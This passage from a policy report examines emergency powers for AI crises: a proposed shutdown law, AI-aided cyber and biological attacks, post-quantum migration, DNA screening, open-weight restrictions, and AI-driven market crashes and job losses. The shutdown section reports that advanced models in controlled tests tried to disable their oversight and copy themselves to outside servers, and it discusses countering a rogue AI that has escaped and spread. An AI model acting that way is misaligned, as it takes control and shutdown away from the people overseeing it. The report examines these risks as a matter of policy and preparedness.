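The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, addressed a similar weakness in its 2024 report on AI incident reporting. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but Britain's technology department had no reliable central picture of them. The centre recommended that government bodies report failures of the AI they use, that regulators look for gaps in the incident data they collect, and that the department pilot an incident database. Such a database would help people learn from a series of failures, but a minister could not use it to find out which data centre to call in an emergency.

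If a model escaped its developer's control, Britain would fall back on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows ministers to make emergency regulations when existing law is not enough. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30. The Kill Switch Act could include both limits.

Exercises are the easiest way to find out whether these proposals would work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, argues that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but someone must also know what evidence justifies it, who may order it and whether the procedure has been tested. California's government published recommendations in November that include emergency shutdown powers, so it could run such an exercise with developers before writing its rules.

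### Objections to a shutdown power

Many people worry first that a president could use a kill switch against a company that had displeased him. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department forced its models offline. The Kill Switch Act would let one cabinet secretary decide that a model had pursued an unintended goal. The company's first appeal would go to that same secretary, and the information it submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

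Supporters of the bill can reply that the administration has already shut down a model using its export power, which has fewer safeguards. The bill would allow an order only after a specified kind of incident, and would require a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the order in court. But it leaves the export power in place, so an administration could still choose whichever law suited it. The reply would be much stronger if the bill made orders expire after a week or two unless a judge extended them.

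A shutdown could also do more damage than the model would. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos, companies and government offices lost a tool they relied on, and a hospital or bank that had built its systems around a model could fare worse. A law requiring an off switch is also hard to reconcile with President Trump's June memorandum, which was meant to stop companies from switching off military AI. The bill's graduated measures help because a developer could often suspend one group of agents, or return customers to an earlier model, and leave the rest running. Stopping OpenAI's internal test in July would not have interrupted service for any customers. But backups have to exist before the emergency, and the bill only requires CISA to consider mandating them.

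Some critics doubt that the switch would work on the systems that most need one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, says advanced models in controlled tests have already tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Whatever the software does, a developer can cut the power or network connection to its own machines, which works as long as the model is only on those machines. A shutdown rule should therefore cover physical controls as well as software, and someone should test them regularly.

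Open-weight models are the hardest case. The Kill Switch Act does not cover a developer that only publishes weights for others to download, and an order could not recall the downloaded copies anyway. CISA would have to consider how companies release their weights when it revised the definitions. Officials could also ask large cloud companies to stop hosting a dangerous model, which would slow down ordinary users and some criminals but would not stop a group with its own hardware.

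The same problem arises if a closed model copies itself outside its developer's systems. RAND's Michael Vermeer examined the remaining options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): high-altitude nuclear explosions to destroy electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and other AI systems built to hunt the first one. He concluded that they might not work against an AI that had spread around the world, and that some would themselves be catastrophic. Laws on shutdown are therefore most useful in the hours before a model's weights leave the developer's systems, so early detection and strong isolation at the developer are more urgent than a larger fine.

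## What would fit a cyberattack or biological attack aided by AI?

In an AI-aided attack, officials would have to stop the attacker and protect the targets, and switching off the model might do neither. The model would usually be doing what its user asked, perhaps on a server its developer doesn't know about, and an off switch works only on a model that is still on its developer's machines. Software companies can repair a flaw within weeks, but vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare, so more of the response to a biological attack has to be ready beforehand.

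### Attacks on hospitals, banks and utilities

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model about as good at hacking as Mythos. Over the next few weeks, criminals use it against hospitals, regional banks and water companies that run old software. Hospitals cancel operations, and bank customers cannot access their money. Each attack resembles earlier ransomware attacks, but there are far too many for the available specialists to handle.

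On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that operators of critical infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-aided cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help repair weaknesses that had built up for years (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)). Some signatories sell tools for making these repairs. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no such commercial interest, expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

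The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so by that estimate an open equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027.

Once the weights are public, restricting the model achieves little. Users can run it offline, where the developer cannot suspend an account, read the logs or fix a safeguard. If hosting sites and cloud companies dropped the model at the government's request, security staff at law-abiding hospitals would lose access to it, while people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

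### Emergency patching and early access

The most useful immediate response would be to help the targets repair their systems. A software update doesn't help until someone installs it, as WannaCry showed, and a small water company may have no one assigned to do that. The Stimson Center points out that Mythos is very good at finding flaws but doesn't solve the problem of patching them, and that the people who handle reports of flaws already struggle to keep up.

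The 2021 infrastructure law already provides part of a response. It lets the homeland security secretary declare a "significant incident" when a serious cyberattack has happened or is likely to happen imminently. CISA can then draw on a fund to help public bodies and private companies. The secretary could therefore act when a dangerous model is released, before any attack happens.

The fund is small, however. Congress gave it $20 million a year for five years, while WannaCry alone cost Britain's health service £92 million. After a ransomware attack on the payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, the US government advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals and doctors. That money kept them solvent but was not meant for repairing software. A ready-made bill could refill the cyber fund and let CISA hire contractors to install updates for operators with few staff. But the Trump administration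 has proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million.

Compulsory standards for the operators are harder to introduce. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency relied on an existing law to tell states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems. Several states and water-industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within months. A new statute could settle the question of authority, but small utilities would still need money to comply.

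Early access lets defenders use a powerful model before attackers can. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks had such access to a private version of Mythos. The voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 could give defenders similar access before an open-weight release if the developer agreed to delay publication. A foreign developer would have little reason to agree, and many of the best open models are Chinese. Early access also favours organisations that write their own software. A hospital has to wait for its suppliers to provide fixes, and some of them may no longer support the equipment it uses.

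### Checks on customers

A developer that hosts its own model can verify that a customer is a security professional before allowing riskier requests. This is more precise than the June export letter, which blocked people by nationality. The check doesn't work on downloaded models, but the largest open models need expensive hardware that many attackers would have to rent.

The government could ask cloud companies to check who is renting their computers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule grew out of an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the Biden administration left office without making it final. It would need changes to fit this crisis because it covers foreign customers and the training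 of models, while the danger would come from anyone who ran a finished model. Even then, a careful criminal could use a false identity or stolen machines. The checks would do more to help investigators, who would have a billing record to follow, than to prevent attacks.

### A weakness in cryptography now in use

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves that a website or software update comes from where it appears to. It protects bank logins, private calls and the systems that run power grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. A hostile government that found a usable weakness might read other people's traffic for years without anyone noticing. If criminals found one, banks could become unable to tell real customers from impostors, and software companies could become unable to tell real updates from fake ones.

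The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December 2026 have not led to either outcome, but they come closer than anything before them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher, but these attacks did not affect systems in use. The newer weaknesses do affect systems in use, and according to Anthropic they lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. An ordinary software patch cannot fix them, so users have to change to different algorithms.

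Those algorithms are available. Researchers developed post-quantum cryptography to withstand future quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST published the first three standards for it in 2024. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in them and urged organisations to switch to them faster, starting with critical systems.

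Officials disagree slightly about how urgent the response is. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. The NSA and two other American agencies were also calm in public, but the NSA wanted the most sensitive networks to speed up at once because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the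 first half of 2027.

Governments have more policy already written for this crisis than for any other kind of AI-aided attack. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on moving to post-quantum cryptography. According to Matishak and Martin, the most important federal systems must adopt the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition, though that date may apply only to the most important systems. New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The NSA has also told operators to list the cryptography they use, find equipment that cannot be updated, and in some cases use larger versions of older algorithms as a stopgap.

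Few of these deadlines bind private hospitals or banks. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure operators without the money or staff to keep up. The missing proposal would therefore require those operators to finish the inventory by one date and the replacement by a later one, and would fund the work.

Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would be like the Y2K repairs without the years of planning and testing, and that important systems could fail during the change. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed how much damage one bad change can do in a day. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. An emergency law should set an order of priority, because requiring everyone to replace everything at once would leave hospitals competing with retailers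 for the same engineers.

### Secrecy and limits on research

Specialists have guessed which algorithm is affected, but their guesses are unconfirmed, and the secrecy makes it harder for a hospital to decide what to replace first. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical weaknesses. Legislators could revive the bill senators introduced after WannaCry, extend it to such weaknesses, and give NIST a say in whether to disclose flaws.

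Officials may instead restrict AI code-breaking research. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, relies on two anonymous sources who described draft rules the NSA had shared with AI companies. The rules would require security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users could do. The sources also said Google and other companies had paused such research at the NSA's request. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. It is unclear whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

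Sam Altman of OpenAI defended the government's role, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue". A published method could help attackers before defenders finish replacing the weak algorithm. But cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many people have tried and failed to break it. In the 1990s the US government tried to control strong encryption programs and eventually gave up. Delaying publication of a particular attack until a fixed date, while briefing independent experts, would protect users and restrict research less than requiring clearances for a whole field.

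### What would a biological crisis look like?

A biological crisis might begin with an arrest, or with an outbreak that doctors cannot explain. AI would most likely have given someone who intended harm some of the expertise they lacked. Governments would respond to an outbreak as they do to any epidemic, with testing, treatment and limits on travel, and would address the source only once they had some idea of what it was.

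Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that checking models before release would not be enough, and that governments may also need to monitor for new pathogens and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected screening and model safeguards together to offset most of the risk added by more capable AI.

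### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA from companies, which make them from a sequence the laboratory sends. Before making the DNA, a company that screens its orders uses software to compare the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A specialist examines any match, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. It can ask for more information, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

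In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI design tools could alter harmful proteins enough for some screening software to miss them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated versions caught most of the altered sequences but not all. A list of banned sequences will go out of date, so a law should require companies to pass regular tests of their screening.

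The US health department first published screening guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023, but both versions were voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, promise to screen and, by the group's own estimate, have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework under which researchers using federal money would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. The administration's AI plan that July again called for compulsory screening in federally funded research, but the deadline passed without a replacement.

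Presidents of both parties, many scientists and AI companies have supported screening DNA orders, but it has stayed largely voluntary. A company that screens has to pay specialists and accept delayed orders, while everyone shares the benefit, and customers in a hurry can go to a rival that does not screen. Making screening a condition of federal grants needs no new statute, but the condition does not cover buyers who use private money, and a new president can suspend it. The proposal has had years of what Kingdon calls "softening up," but no attack using mail-order DNA has forced it onto the agenda, and leaders have not felt they had to act.

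### The bill before Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in early 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to issue binding rules requiring gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, with checks on whether the screening works. Because the rules would bind sellers regardless of who was paying, they would close the gap left by conditions on grants. An earlier bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023, would have given the job to the Department of Health and Human Services, but Congress did not pass it. Like the frontier AI bills, the new bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

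The bill is already drafted and puts a department in charge, but Commerce would still have to write the rules before screening became compulsory. An emergency version could make the 2024 framework's practices binding on every seller for a year while officials wrote permanent rules. It would need to include money for inspectors. It would also need to cover machines that let laboratories print their own DNA, or some buyers would use those instead of ordering from companies.

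A purely American rule would leave customers free to order from abroad. Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is also voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory. If the American and European rules used the same tests, a company could meet both with one system, and refusing imports from sellers that met neither would be easier.

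### Safeguards on chatbots and biological design tools

Developers of general-purpose models already block some biological questions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, requests that set off its filters for biology, chemistry or hacking went to an older, weaker model. Such filters sometimes refuse students and doctors, so legitimate researchers also need a way to get verified access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk of a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. Legislators could add one and have government testers check that a model's safeguards meet it before release.

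Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, that help scientists design new molecules. University groups make many of them and publish the weights so that others can check and build on the work. Most cost far less to train than a frontier model, so a law that covers only models trained with at least $100 million of computing power, as the Kill Switch Act does, would miss them. Biden's 2023 order on AI set the computing-power threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences at one-thousandth of the threshold for other models. Trump rescinded the order, but a future bill could reuse the lower threshold.

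A model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. Some biosecurity specialists would instead judge tools by what they can do and limit the riskiest to a managed service, where the provider knows its users and keeps records. Others would restrict a small amount of especially sensitive training data. The developers of Evo 2, a large model of DNA published in 2025, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Vaccine researchers have reason to object to such gaps, so these limits need a body that can grant exceptions quickly, and no American agency clearly has that job.

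### How quickly could investigators establish AI's role?

After a cyberattack, a developer that hosted the model can search its logs and may know within days whether the attackers used it, as OpenAI did once it looked. If the attackers ran an open-weight model themselves, investigators might find traces on a seized or rented machine, but they might never prove that a person could not have written the same code.

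Some mathematical weaknesses are easier to confirm than others. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code. A subtler result may require a machine-checked proof, and experts still have to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. No one can tell from a valid attack whether an AI found it. In December the public learned of AI's role because the companies disclosed it.

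A biological attack is likely to take the longest to trace. Someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians in the autumn of 2001, and the FBI did not publicly name its suspect until 2008. Investigators would also have to prove that a chatbot had helped the culprit. Records of DNA orders and of conversations with a hosted model could shorten the investigation, if a law had required companies to keep them.

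After the 2001 anthrax attacks, Congress passed a law that tightened control of dangerous pathogens and paid for medical stockpiles. It did so by June 2002, six years before anyone could name a suspect, because the measures made sense whoever was responsible. The same is true of most proposals for responding to AI-aided attacks.

| Response | Does it depend on proving AI's role? | Existing text | Main gap |
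|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patching | No | 2021 incident fund | Too little money |
| Early access for defenders | No | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary |
| Cloud customer checks | No | Commerce proposal of 2024 | Covers only foreign customers |
| Post-quantum migration | No | NIST standards and Executive Order 14412 | Few duties on private operators |
| DNA synthesis screening | No | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Detailed rules still to be written |
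| Limits on open-weight releases | Largely, for political support | EU AI Act, in part | No agreed test without safeguards |

### Would a ban on open-weight models help?

After a serious attack, some politicians would probably call for a general ban on publishing model weights, which would be simple to draft. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect security agencies to find a ban easy to argue for if nobody has prepared an alternative, since they have little sympathy for Silicon Valley's attachment to open models.

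Supporters of a ban on publishing model weights would have a serious argument. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or watch for misuse, as a closed developer can after a mistake. If a model could give many people real help with a biological weapon, waiting for evidence of harm would mean waiting until people had died, and no later law could retrieve the files.

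The Stimson Center argues against restricting open models, even on security grounds. It says closed models from other countries will reach the same abilities, so a ban would gain a little time at most. Open models let outside researchers look for faults, and let poorer countries adapt a system cheaply without depending on an American company that the US government can order to cut them off. If American developers stopped publishing, users would turn to Chinese models. Restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and divert money and attention from repairing weak systems.

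These arguments are stronger for hacking than for biology. Delaying the release of a model's weights for a limited time makes sense when defenders can use the time to install patches, and there is little reason to withhold the weights afterwards. Defenders against a biological danger may need years. Over that period, the main argument for openness, that everyone will soon have the ability anyway, becomes an argument for slowing its spread. A ban on all open weights would not account for this difference, and it would also cover thousands of small models that don't help with either kind of attack.

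The US government has no easy legal way to ban the publication of model weights. Export rules generally exempt published technology. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models excluded open ones, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. Courts might also treat publishing weights as speech, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, although weights are lists of numbers that people can't read the way they read code. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risks. Developers of models that do must assess and reduce those risks before release.

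A narrower American rule could require a test before publication with the model's safeguards removed, because attackers will use that version. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the Commerce Department's testing centre to begin such work now, since it cannot invent a fair test in the middle of a crisis. Developers have some ways to pass, such as removing dangerous biological material from the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that doing this for a small model made the ability much harder to restore later, though the model could still use such information if someone supplied it. If a model failed on hacking, its developer could delay publication while defenders made repairs. A model that failed on biology would be available only through a hosted service until its developer could show that the danger had gone.

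## What would fit an AI market crash or sudden job losses?

An economic crisis could happen even if every AI system worked as intended. Investors could lose confidence in AI companies, or employers could replace staff with AI. Rules on testing AI systems and shutting them down would do little in either case. Governments would turn to central banks and labour departments, whose emergency tools mostly date from earlier recessions.

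### How could losses on AI reach lenders?

Large technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of their own cash, but by 2025 their plans cost more than that cash could cover. That December, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. Outside investors would supply about half, mostly as loans.

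In a typical deal, an AI developer signs a long contract to rent computing power. A separate company, set up to own the data centre, borrows against that contract from insurers or private credit funds, and some of those funds borrow from banks. If the developer's sales disappoint and it stops paying rent, the data-centre company cannot pay its lenders. They can seize the building, but it may be worth much less than they are owed. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found that most of this debt runs for more than ten years, while a data centre can become outdated much sooner if it cannot support the latest chips.

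Circular financing makes it harder to judge how strong those sales are. A chipmaker invests in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports higher revenue, which helps justify a higher share price. If the developer runs short of money, the chipmaker loses both a customer and an investment.

A fall in share prices could do damage beyond the stock market. AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies in June 2026, up from a quarter in 2022, and hedge funds had borrowed heavily to buy shares. A fund that has to repay loans in a falling market may also sell government bonds, which raises borrowing costs for everyone.

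### The autumn sell-off

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, reached a record on 6 October 2026. On 5 November, after midterm voters had backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a drop of at least 10 per cent from its peak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the companies that had borrowed most to build data centres, had lost at least half their value since the October record, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a new high, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

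The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November, a day after another steep fall. It described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expected the hyperscalers (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) to issue more than $305 billion of bonds during the year, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put their debts and other commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, so it measures what the companies may have to pay, not expected losses.

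American figures are similar. The Federal Reserve found that seven technology companies had about $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt (Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026)). The same companies had more than $800 billion of ordinary debt. The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, and the funds and utilities connected to them (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026)).

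Share prices fell again on 4 December. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, dropped nearly 8 per cent after delaying its quarterly accounts because of a serious weakness in its internal financial controls. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running at $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below its target, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026).

None of this amounted to a financial crisis. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had made the falls in share prices worse but that the effects on other markets were limited. In July its staff had modelled a much larger crash, in which US shares fell 45 per cent over 18 months and companies' borrowing costs jumped. In that scenario British output fell by 2.2 percentage points, a serious recession, but the Bank's earlier tests suggested that UK banks could survive it. The result depends partly on assuming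 that government bond markets would keep working, and it reflects a time when AI companies owed less than they are likely to owe in 2028.

### Which financial tools exist already?

American stock exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if it falls 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the rest of the day. The fall on 5 November was too small to trigger the first pause. A halt gives traders time to check whether a rumour is true, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem if data centres are unprofitable.

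Central banks can lend to a sound bank that needs cash quickly. In an emergency, the Federal Reserve can lend more widely with the Treasury secretary's approval. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, such lending has to be open to a broad group of borrowers, and the Fed may not use it to rescue one insolvent company. Under these rules, the Fed could lend to steady the market for data-centre bonds but not to save a single bankrupt AI developer. In Britain, regulators make banks hold an extra layer of capital, currently 2 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, which the Bank of England can release in a downturn so that they keep lending.

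Stress tests show whether banks could absorb heavy losses. All 32 banks passed the Federal Reserve's test in June 2026, with more than $708 billion in hypothetical loan losses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US Fed says large banks in good shape to weather severe recession*. But *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (Daly, 2026) describes the scenario as a collapse in real estate, and the test does not cover the private credit funds that hold much of the AI debt. The Bank of England is running a separate exercise on how stress would spread through private markets. The Fed could add an AI crash to its next test without new legislation.

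### Disclosure, and plans for a provider's failure

Before a crash, investors and regulators would need to know who owes what. After Enron hid debts in separate companies, the SEC made listed companies explain such arrangements in a dedicated section of the annual report and list their future obligations in a table. It dropped both requirements in 2020. The SEC could help by restoring them and adding a line for money that a company has invested in its own customers. It would have to consult the public first, so it should begin before a crisis.

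Current bills deal with other subjects. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed in July that large data centres disclose their energy and water use, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced that he would reintroduce a bill requiring financial regulators to deal with AI-generated content that could disrupt markets. That bill would suit a panic caused by a faked video, but not one caused by bad loans.

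A crash could also bankrupt a company whose models other businesses rely on. Britain's Critical Third Party regime, created by a 2023 law, partly addresses this. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set standards for it. The regime would cover a model that banks use, but not one that only hospitals depend on. In July the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation.

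Large American banks already have to file plans for an orderly failure, and legislators could require the same of major model providers. A provider would list the customers that could not operate without it, set aside enough cash to keep its servers running for perhaps 90 days, and help those customers move to another model. The requirement could apply to providers with more than a set number of hospitals, banks and utilities under contract, which officials can count. The plan should also specify who guards the model's weights during a bankruptcy, because creditors will want to sell them.

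### What does the evidence on jobs show?

Studies published in 2026 differ on whether AI is reducing young people's employment. In a August paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers were laid off.

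The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but could not detect a fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians also struggled to find work in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, was at least partly responsible.

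Together, the studies fit a slow loss of entry-level openings better than a wave of layoffs. A wave could still come, and Sen. Mark Warner expects significant white-collar job losses within two to five years (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). But this is a politician's forecast, and nobody has observed such losses yet.

### Benefits that start automatically

The United States already has an automatic trigger for extending unemployment benefits, which most states pay for up to 26 weeks. Under a 1970 law, a state adds 13 weeks when the share of insured workers drawing benefits averages at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. States can also adopt a second trigger, which starts at a total unemployment rate of 6.5 per cent. Anyone can check these conditions from published figures, but the thresholds are high. In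 a labour force of 170 million with 4 per cent unemployment, another 4.25 million people would have to become unemployed for the national rate to reach 6.5 per cent.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a more sensitive trigger in 2019. It activates when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. Sahm wanted it to start payments to households, but Congress could use it to extend unemployment benefits instead.

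Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.0 per cent, so the threshold is 4.5. In February about a million people across the economy lose their jobs, and the rate rises to 4.6 per cent and stays there. The three-month average is 4.2 per cent in February, 4.4 in March and 4.6 in April. The longer benefits become available when the government publishes the April figure in early May, well before the 26 weeks of ordinary benefits run out.

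Suppose job losses fall on workers under 26 in a few occupations, such as programming and customer service. Of 2.5 million such workers, 500,000 lose their jobs. Three in five look for new ones, and the rest go back to college or give up looking, so official unemployment figures no longer include them.

| | Before | A million losses across the economy | 500,000 losses among young workers |
|---|---|---|---|
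| Labour force | 170.0 million | 170.0 million | 169.8 million |
| Unemployed | 6.8 million | 7.8 million | 7.1 million |
| National unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Trigger at 4.5% | Not met | Met in April | Not met |

If 100,000 people in the young group were unemployed at the start, the group's unemployment rate would rise from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent. The national trigger would still not be met, even if all 500,000 kept looking for work.

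The actual figures for November 2026 show a milder version of this problem. The United States lost jobs while its unemployment rate fell to 4 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). One month of data is weak evidence, however, because the loss was only about 6,000 jobs and the two figures come from different surveys.

A second trigger could use the share of people in their early twenties who have a job, because the unemployment rate leaves out those who have stopped looking. It would need to use an average over several months, since survey figures for small groups fluctuate. But many recent graduates have not worked long enough to qualify for ordinary benefits, so extending those benefits would not help them. In 2020, Congress covered many such people with a temporary pandemic programme, including some who had been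 about to start a job. Legislators could reuse the text of that law with stronger identity checks, because fraudsters took a great deal of the money.

### Transition funds and layoff notices

Warner's bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would do more for these young workers than a national trigger. It gives priority to recent graduates and entry-level workers facing a decline in hiring, along with people who have already lost jobs. It would pay for training, help employers keep or redeploy staff, and test ideas such as wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

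Workers would not have to prove that AI was the sole or main cause of their trouble. This avoids a weakness of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an older programme that helped people who lost jobs to foreign competition only if the Labor Department certified that trade had caused their job losses. That programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress let the programme's authority lapse.

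However, the bill has no automatic trigger, so Congress would have to approve the spending. The bill mentions tying the fund to labour market indicators only as a topic for a report due four to five years after enactment, just before the fund expires. The money would come from ending a tax break that lets companies immediately deduct the cost of AI data-centre equipment. If a crash stopped data-centre construction, the fund would lose income just as more people needed help. The text also needs correcting where it lists "animation", presumably meaning automation, among the changes threatening jobs.

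Requiring employers to report AI's role in layoffs would be easier to put into effect because federal law has, since 1988, required them to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act draft would require employers to say when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, estimate the share of job losses it caused, and describe any retraining they had offered. Connecticut has enacted a simpler requirement that employers tell the state's Labor Department whether a mass layoff is related to their use of AI.

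Employers may answer no because they fear bad publicity, or yes because investors may like to hear that AI is cutting costs. Layoff notices also don't capture the pattern that the French study found, because a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to report. Warner's bill would pay states to collect job titles and hours along with the wage records they already keep, and this data would show a fall in junior hiring.

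### Slow losses and fast rescues

Job losses are harder to notice when companies advertise fewer jobs than when they close a factory. A graduate who gets no interviews may blame the economy or their choice of degree. Losses this gradual rarely become a focusing event. American manufacturing lost almost 6 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, and Congress responded mainly by enlarging existing programmes. In March 2020, by contrast, new claims for unemployment benefits rose from under 300,000 one week to more than 3 million the next. The president signed a $2 trillion relief law the day after the government published the higher figure.

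A market crash would be sudden enough to prompt rapid government action, but the people demanding help would include the AI industry and its lenders. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress approved up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees for airlines within 11 days, but it did not pass the airport security law until November. Legislators followed the same order in the 2008 financial crisis, when they rescued the banks first and passed new rules for their conduct later.

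An AI company's executives could add that its collapse would give China the lead in AI. They could also blame regulation, because fear of limits on data centres helped cause the November sell-off. The Trump administration has argued against a rescue. David Sacks said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one of the five or so leading developers failed, others would take its place. This is a reasonable answer if one company fails, but in a crash several might run out of money at once.

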